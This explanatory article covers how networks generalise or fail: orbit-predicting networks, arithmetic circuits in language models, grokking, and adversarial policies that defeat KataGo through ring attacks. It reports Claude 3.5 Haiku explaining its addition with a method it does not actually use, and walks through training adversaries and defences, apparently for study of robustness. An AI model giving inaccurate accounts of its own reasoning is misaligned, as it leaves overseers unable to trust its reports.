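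What such a network represented then depended on how many earlier positions it could use. When it could use 100, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. When it could use two, the reverse was true, and the probes accounted for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

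This is less surprising than it may sound. Over a short time step Δt, Newtonian mechanics gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives a planet's current and previous positions needs only the acceleration to predict the next position. Acceleration is proportional to force for a planet of given mass, so if the prediction is accurate, a weighted sum of the network's output and its two inputs gives roughly the right force. The force therefore hardly counts as emergent in the sense of Li and colleagues. The task was also easier than in the 2025 study, because every sun had the same mass.

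The Keplerian networks predicted better because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. Training for accurate predictions therefore did not favor Newton's method, and the researchers had to impose it by withholding most of the past positions.

### Do the results apply to large models?

One objection is that these networks learned only from puzzle solutions, routes or orbits, whereas large language models learn from text that includes physics books and street directions. The AI Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticizes a common argument in which researchers concede that language models do impressive things, find a simple problem that the models fail, and draw a sweeping conclusion.

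The 2024 study also tested GPT-4, which solved every logic puzzle about the seating of three people when the clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models mostly predicted the other forces poorly. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the test shows only that the models failed to recognise where a law applied, and they may still have known the law.

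Language models have also failed at sliding puzzles. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes one that defeated models from early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its author was certain that training on such tasks would remove the failures, but took them as a sign that the models' other training had not carried over to a simple new problem. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the smaller 8-puzzle without letting them run code. Even when a program supplied the legal moves, none of them solved a puzzle.

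These results are dated. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still found uneven abilities in Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of November 2026, but wrote that the unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". An experienced user's judgement is not a controlled test, but it is a good reason not to assume that current models fail on the same puzzles.

The small networks are more useful as evidence about how such failures arise. In the 15 puzzle, researchers can count the boards and work out which are rare, but nobody can do this for everything a large model might encounter. Making a network larger also does not reliably prevent the failures. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a much narrower network on random walks, 3.3 per cent of its routes contained an illegal move, compared with 8.5 per cent for the larger network.

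### Training on the rare states

If the problem is missing data, one remedy is to add it. For the 15 puzzle, a program could generate as many easy starting boards as needed by making a few random moves from the solved board and recording the way back. Beckmann and colleagues similarly suggest training the taxi network on states late in a trip and far from the destination. Both remedies require knowing which states are missing, and finding them for the taxi network took a detailed study of its activations.

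Broader data can help even without such knowledge, as the random walks did. *From Word to World* (2025) reports a similar pattern in large language models trained to simulate text-based environments. With enough suitable data, the models kept track of the environment over long interactions, but their robustness depended on whether the data covered the behaviour they later encountered.

Broader training coverage does not remove every failure. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained transformers on lists of chess moves, then tried to make them play illegal moves by pitting them against programs that always moved legally. Against a program that moved at random, a network trained on 500,000 random games eventually made an illegal move in 95 per cent of games. With 10 million training games, this fell to 67 per cent.

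A network trained on 16 million human games did so in only 11 per cent, so random training data are not always best. The comparison may overstate that network's advantage, because a network that plays well can checkmate a random opponent before many strange positions arise.

Balogh and Jelasity also used a program that chose each move to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. It got one in 99.6 per cent of games against the network trained on 500,000 random games, and in 97.2 per cent against the one trained on 10 million. Training on twenty times as much data prevented nearly a third of the failures against a random opponent, but hardly any against this program.

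## How language models do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models released between 2021 and 2024: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They found that the models do arithmetic with a combination of heuristics, rather than an exact algorithm learned from the training text or memorised answers to small sums. Most of the details below come from the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion weights and 32 layers.

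### Finding the circuit

Language models read text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. Llama 3 has a token for every number from 0 to 999, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and the answer, 158, is one. The model therefore has to produce the whole answer in a single forward pass, one run through its layers.

To find the parts involved, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. For each attention head and each layer of neurons, they copied the activation at one token from a problem such as 21 + 17 into the run on 226 − 68, and checked whether the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose. The results suggested three stages:

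1. Neurons in the first layer add facts about each number to its token. One fires for numbers that end in 8, and another for numbers above 100.
2. A few attention heads copy these facts, and the operation, to the last token, the equals sign.
3. Neurons in the second half of the model use the copied information to raise the logit of the right answer.

The researchers tested whether this circuit was sufficient by setting every component outside it to that component's average activation. They then compared the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operations, and they concluded that it accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance. This figure is based on logits, so it does not mean that the circuit got 96 per cent of the answers right.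 Multiplication scored lowest, at 0.90, although its circuit had 20 attention heads and the others had six each.

About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for a high score. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

### How small pushes add up to 158

One of these neurons, number 12,439 in layer 24, fires on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180. This raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The neuron cannot distinguish 158 from 157, so, like the local rules in Othello-GPT, it is useful only in combination with others.

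Nikankin and colleagues found several types of heuristic. Some neurons respond when one of the two numbers or the answer lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder, or has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Others respond when the two numbers are equal. In division, some neurons make a small set of unrelated answers more likely. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of directly making any answer more likely.

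A toy version with four rules shows how such heuristics can single out one number. Each rule can apply to 226 − 68 before anyone has worked out the answer:

- A rough estimate puts the answer between 150 and 180.
- Another rough estimate puts it between 130 and 160.
- The numbers end in 6 and 8, so the answer ends in 8.
- The numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 3, so the answer leaves a remainder of 2.

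Suppose each rule adds one point to every number that fits it:

| Answer | 150–180 | 130–160 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 152 or 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No other number from 0 to 999 scores more than 2. If one point adds 1 to the logit, 158 is the most likely answer but has a probability of only 2.6 per cent, because there are 999 alternatives. If one point adds 5, the probability is 98 per cent. In the real model, many neurons each add a small amount to an answer's logit, and together they can give that answer a high probability.

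The toy model can also work with one rule missing, depending on the rule. If we remove one of the range rules or the remainder rule, 158 still comes first. If we remove the rule about the last digit, 158 ties with 152 and 155.

### Testing the heuristics

To classify the neurons, the researchers compared the problems that activated each one most strongly with the problems to which a given heuristic applied. If at least 60 per cent of the problems matched, they assigned the neuron to that heuristic. They could classify 91 per cent of the top neurons this way. Some labels are probably loose, because the threshold was only 60 per cent and the list of candidate heuristics was long, so the ablation results are stronger evidence.

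When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95 per cent to 66 per cent on average. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. The model still got most of the affected problems right, partly because other heuristics supported the same answers, as in the toy version. Some neurons also hadn't been firing on problems that fitted their heuristic, so switching them off made no difference on those problems.

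In another test, the researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to each problem and switched off neurons that implemented them. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

The heuristics may also help explain wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On the wrong ones, the applicable heuristic neurons gave the correct number slightly less support in total. There were more of these neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. In the toy version, this would be like a last-digit rule that applies to 226 − 68 but fires too weakly to separate 158 from 155. The difference and the sample were both small, so other causes may also contribute.

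To see how the heuristics form, the researchers examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at 13 points during training. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each point, the ones already present accounted for an average of 79 per cent of what all the heuristics contributed. Removing the heuristics for a problem ruined accuracy even in the earliest copy, so the model does not seem to have switched from another method. However, that copy was already good at arithmetic, and the study did not cover earlier training.

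### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Knowing when a neuron fires does not explain what computation made it fire. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced more of the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features, which are usually easier to interpret. They mapped how these features influenced each other on a given prompt, then checked the main steps by changing the same features in the original model.

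"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other path computes only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

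The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Such a step is useful because a simple neuron that reads the digits directly cannot detect every pair with a sum of 5 and nothing else. The neuron adds up a contribution from each digit and fires if the total is high enough. Suppose it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four digits, so their two totals add up to the same amount as the first two, and at least one of them must make the neuron fire too. A network can get around this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the results.

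When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the tracing found a different one. Some of the model's features correspond to the 6 + 9 step, but the model uses a rough estimate of the sum instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own method of adding as it was trained to predict the right numbers.

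The same 6 + 9 feature was active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of astronomical observations, it helped predict the minute at which a measurement would end. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was adding.

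These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even those explanations capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Addition by trigonometry

A third account begins with how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each number has a position on a line and on four circles. On a circle with period T, the number a has the coordinates

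cos(360° × a / T) and sin(360° × a / T)

The four circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle together form a helix, like a coiled spring, and the researchers also call the version with four circles a helix.

To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
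| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough to identify the answer if its angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so the same error is much less likely to change the last digit.

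Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They changed the first number of a sum in GPT-J's prompt, then restored the original number's full activation, which raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. Using a reconstruction from the helix's nine coordinates instead raised it by 7.21, and using a standard statistical summary raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work.

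They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, because adding angles resembles turning the hands of a clock.

They did not find the exact step that combines the angles. They suspect that the network uses identities such as

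cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

but could not isolate this calculation. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three, the helix of the sum had less influence on the answer than in the other two.

Later work found the same mechanism in other tasks. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B names the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February. The related paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), trained probes on ordinary addition and used them to change the model's answers about hours, months and weekdays. The circles still had periods of 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7. However, the researchers had to make the circles many times larger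 than normal to change the answers, so Goodfire calls the evidence incomplete.

### Where the three accounts agree

In all three accounts, the model calculates several partial facts about the answer at once and combines them at the end, rather than working through the digits from right to left. Some of these facts are about the answer's rough size, and others are about its remainders.

A single neuron can fit more than one account. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the input to many important neurons in GPT-J rises and falls like a wave as the sum increases. For example, a neuron's input might be cos(36° × (sum − 5)), which equals 1 for sums that end in 5 and 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6. If the neuron fires only when its input is above 0.9, it detects sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a heuristic, Lindsey and colleagues might find a similar feature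 on the last-digit path, and in the Clock account its input comes from the circle with period 10.

The accounts differ on how much the waves explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider them only part of the mechanism, and heuristics such as "the two numbers are equal" have no obvious counterpart on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results are compatible with this view. When they replaced the inputs of GPT-J's top neurons with fitted waves, the model kept only about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division and two other tasks, so the model probably uses something else as well for those tasks.

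It is also unclear whether the Clock should count as an algorithm. With exact angles, it would get every sum in its range right, but GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. An exact method behaves like a heuristic when it runs on noisy numbers. Something similar seems to happen in longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of errors in ten-digit addition in which noise pushes an internal carry signal over a boundary, making a digit wrong by one.

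A model's method may also depend on how it divides numbers into tokens. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), when a number takes up several three-digit tokens, the model has to calculate each part of the answer as a remainder after division by 1,000, and circular representations emerge. When the whole answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the representation that appears depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Nikankin and colleagues say their results might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a single account, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

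### Small networks that learn an exact method

The Clock idea came from much smaller networks, in which it works almost perfectly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, the task that Liu and Lu later used. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

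The network learned in three phases, measured in passes through the training data:

- **Memorisation (up to pass 1,400).** The network learns the training answers but does badly on new pairs.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Accuracy on new pairs remains low, but an exact method develops inside the network and gradually takes over from the memorised answers.
- **Clean-up (9,400 to 14,000).** The network loses the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs suddenly rises to nearly 100 per cent.

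Researchers call this delayed success on new examples grokking. By separating the two methods, Nanda and colleagues showed that the network learns the rule gradually, even though its outputs barely change for thousands of passes and then suddenly improve on new pairs. The finished network adds numbers with five waves. Nanda and colleagues removed those waves from the network's output at earlier points in training and measured the loss on the training examples. This loss rose steadily through the second phase, so the network had begun to depend on the waves long before its accuracy on new pairs improved.

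The finished method gives each possible answer c a logit of approximately

logit of c = sum over k of α × cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each wave has its own strength α. At the right answer, every cosine is 1. One wave would not be enough. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the right one. For k = 35, however, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99. With five equally strong waves, it would score about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

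This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Removing any of the five waves seriously worsened the model's performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

The network ended up using the exact method because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once the network has memorised the training answers, the loss hardly changes the weights any further. But memorising the answers takes larger weights than using the waves, so the penalty pushes the network towards the waves. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the late improvement did not happen. With enough training data, accuracy on training pairs and new pairs rose together, without a delay.

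Gradient descent can therefore produce an algorithm, even in a network that starts by memorising. But that network was trained under favourable conditions, with one small task, no exceptions, and the same examples repeated thousands of times. Sums are only a small part of a language model's training text, and its weights have to serve every other subject too. Even for small networks, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums.

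An exact method can also look like a jumble until someone analyses it in the right way. Small networks learn to multiply with remainders too, but earlier researchers found waves of every frequency in them and suspected a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. For example, when divided by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size left only a few waves.

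Rare cases can again be a problem in ordinary addition. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer that handles the digits in parallel, and found a rare type of sum on which its loss was high. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, later trained a model whose whole method they could verify, including how it handles the rare cases.

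### Symbols, word problems and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether language models, like people, use the same skill for an arithmetic problem however it is written. They gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and in words. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama-3-8B got 97 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in word problems.

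For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's ability to calculate. Keeping them and setting the other neurons in those layers to their average values preserved most of that ability, though addition and subtraction needed fewer neurons than multiplication and division.

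They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

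Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a circuit shared across formats, rather than from separate circuits for each format. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than their percentages make them seem. Many of the shared neurons respond to properties of the answer, such as its last digit, so copying their activations from a successful run largely copies the answer. The repairs show that the answer is read from the same neurons in every format, but the earlier steps could still differ.

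The neurons' roles also changed more between formats than the set of neurons did. Only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons fitted exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats (54 per cent for addition and 20 per cent for multiplication). But most neurons kept part of their role when the format changed, since a neuron can fit several types and the sets for any two formats overlapped by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

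### Written steps and tools

All these experiments examined answers that a network produces in a single forward pass, but today's models often write out intermediate steps first. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, explains that every token a model writes gives it another pass through all its layers, and that the text also serves as a memory for intermediate results. According to *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), language models generally cannot multiply multi-digit numbers without written steps. With steps, a model can calculate 7 × 26 by writing 7 × 2 × 10 = 140 and 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182.

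A model can use heuristics within each pass and still carry out an algorithm across many passes. Column addition involves only 200 different cases, since each column has two digits from 0 to 9 and either a carry or no carry. A model could memorise all 200, or cover them with heuristics, and still add numbers of any length if it wrote the columns in the right order. Small error rates would add up, though, so a model that got each column right 99 per cent of the time would get only about 82 per cent of 20-digit sums right.

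The steps a model writes out may not be its whole calculation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier research in which models followed the written procedure and used shortcuts at the same time, and the two paths met in the later layers. The survey also reports that models could solve some complex problems after writing only a row of dots, so part of the benefit of writing steps can come from the extra passes through the network rather than the content of the steps.

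If a model passes the numbers to a calculator program, its heuristics for addition don't affect the result. The answer is right as long as the model chooses the correct operation and copies the numbers accurately.

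## A weakness shared by champion Go programs

A language model runs its network more times when it writes out steps, and a Go program does something similar when it searches. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, can run its network thousands of times before making a move. With that much search, it plays ordinary games better than any person, but it misjudges one rare kind of position so badly that amateurs who know about it can win.

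### Groups and liberties

In Go, two players, black and white, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

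A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that can no longer escape capture is dead, and players usually leave it on the board and play elsewhere. Much of the skill in Go is judging early which groups are safe and which are dead.

### How KataGo chooses moves and learns

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main outputs of KataGo's network. The policy gives each possible next move a probability, and the value is an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows promising moves down the tree to a new position, which the network evaluates. The result updates the average value of each move that led there, so later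 visits concentrate on the moves that look best.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training pushes the policy towards the moves the search preferred, and the value towards the actual results of the games. The better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. By 2022, training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 version was much stronger than the best human players.

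### An opponent trained to find its errors

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a second program of similar design, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

One adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching at 4,096 visits per move. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 82 per cent of 50 games at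 a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. This creates a loop in which a novice can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices. Some researchers had argued that such loops should become rare in games like Go as players get stronger.

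### The circular group

The adversary wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. It first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo often plays elsewhere. In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

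KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its estimates were far more accurate in games against itself. Like the 15 puzzle network on nearly solved boards, it made highly confident but wrong estimates for positions that its training had hardly covered.

Search does not reliably correct the error, because the same network evaluates the positions in the search tree. If the capture lies beyond the moves the search explores, KataGo still evaluates the ring as safe. In ten lost games, the expert found the last position where KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 search visits, KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten positions. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight.

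With more training, though, the adversary set traps that took longer to close. When KataGo searched ten million visits per move, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 when KataGo searched less. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and let it search a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

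People can exploit this weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even when he gave the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

Other top Go programs share KataGo's fault. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it was searching 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices and should win practically no games against such programs.

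### What is known about the cause

The ring itself triggers the error. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score, the safety of any group or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers also compared the network's activations on such pairs. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly. The same channels differed between the 2022 network and a later one trained on ring positions. When the ring was broken in both positions, these channels showed nothing unusual. The error may start earlier, since the two networks began to diverge clearly around layer 21. Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing these channels improved the evaluation, so the channels may reflect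 the error rather than cause it.

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a more specific explanation in a discussion of the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer, a point on the board receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again.

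For example, suppose a ring of 20 stones has one liberty left. In each layer, every stone passes its clockwise neighbour the total it has received so far, plus any liberty of its own. After 20 layers, each total has gone round the ring once and correctly equals 1. After 40 layers, it equals 2. The network would then treat the ring as needing two moves to capture, when the opponent could capture it in one.

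A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu thinks this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, while the simple method works in more than 99.9 per cent of games. He was over 70 per cent confident in the general idea, but proposed the double counting "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

One objection was that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, and that breaking the ring corrects the evaluation even when the inner group is still surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but other faulty rules could also fail on rings.

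Interpretability research has not settled the question. A researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network wrote in the same discussion that she had not looked at this weakness, and that a group working on a related problem about counting liberties had made little progress. A direct test would be to find the running totals with a probe, lower them for a ring, and check whether KataGo then defends it.

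### Why self-play leaves the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1 per cent of games, while even the exceptions in the Waterbirds dataset were at least fifty times as common.

Self-play may also hide the exceptions that do occur. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, it also gives a low value to moves that attack the ring. The ring survives and seems to have been safe, much as intensive care made asthma look harmless in the pneumonia records. Correcting the rule would take an opponent that attacks rings, which a copy of KataGo is unlikely to do.

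Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, likewise consider self-play a likely cause, because playing an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They reached this view partly by ruling out another explanation, and did not train a comparable program without self-play. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers very few of Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions.

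There is stronger evidence that rings were too rare in training. After the attack became known, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions that already contained rings. Within two months, Wu saw the network's evaluations of many of these positions change dramatically.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested whether training on known ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, or a different kind of network would protect a Go program. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows their best results at high search, with the undefended KataGo of 2022 for comparison:

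| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on known positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developers adopted **training on known positions** as a defence in December 2022, at first in 0.08 per cent of training games and later in a few tenths of a per cent. This stopped the original adversary completely, but the adversary became effective again after further training. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that a new version of the adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 27 per cent at 65,536. KataGo's developers added positions from those games to the training data, but the next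 adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the stronger May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

Another adversary, which did not rely on rings, led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it did less well when KataGo searched more. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the necessary information was available.

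In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games in each round against the adversary and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it had trained against, but the next adversary usually learned another version of the ring attack.

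An adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, despite being trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

To test whether convolution caused the error, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that instead used a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points in a single layer. They estimate that the program plays at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary, which had never played it before.

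The weakness therefore does not require convolution. This is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, though a transformer could also learn a method of counting that fails on rings. His point about missing data applies to both kinds of network.

The successful ring attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally well. The defended networks seem to have learned partial rules for the versions they were trained on, like the separate digit sums for divisibility by 3, rather than one rule for all rings.

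Defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, but in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest developing ways to generate varied attacks using less computation, or methods that help a network generalise from fewer examples. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, which would address self-play directly.

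### Is KataGo superhuman?

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and it is unclear whether a current one would also lose to a newly trained adversary. In a widely reported match in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost the first game against KataGo and won the next two, but the match did not test that question. According to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), he won by securing territory and avoiding fights.

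The match rules also helped Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, both less than his head start. Pelrine had defeated KataGo years earlier while giving it a nine-stone head start, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat the program.

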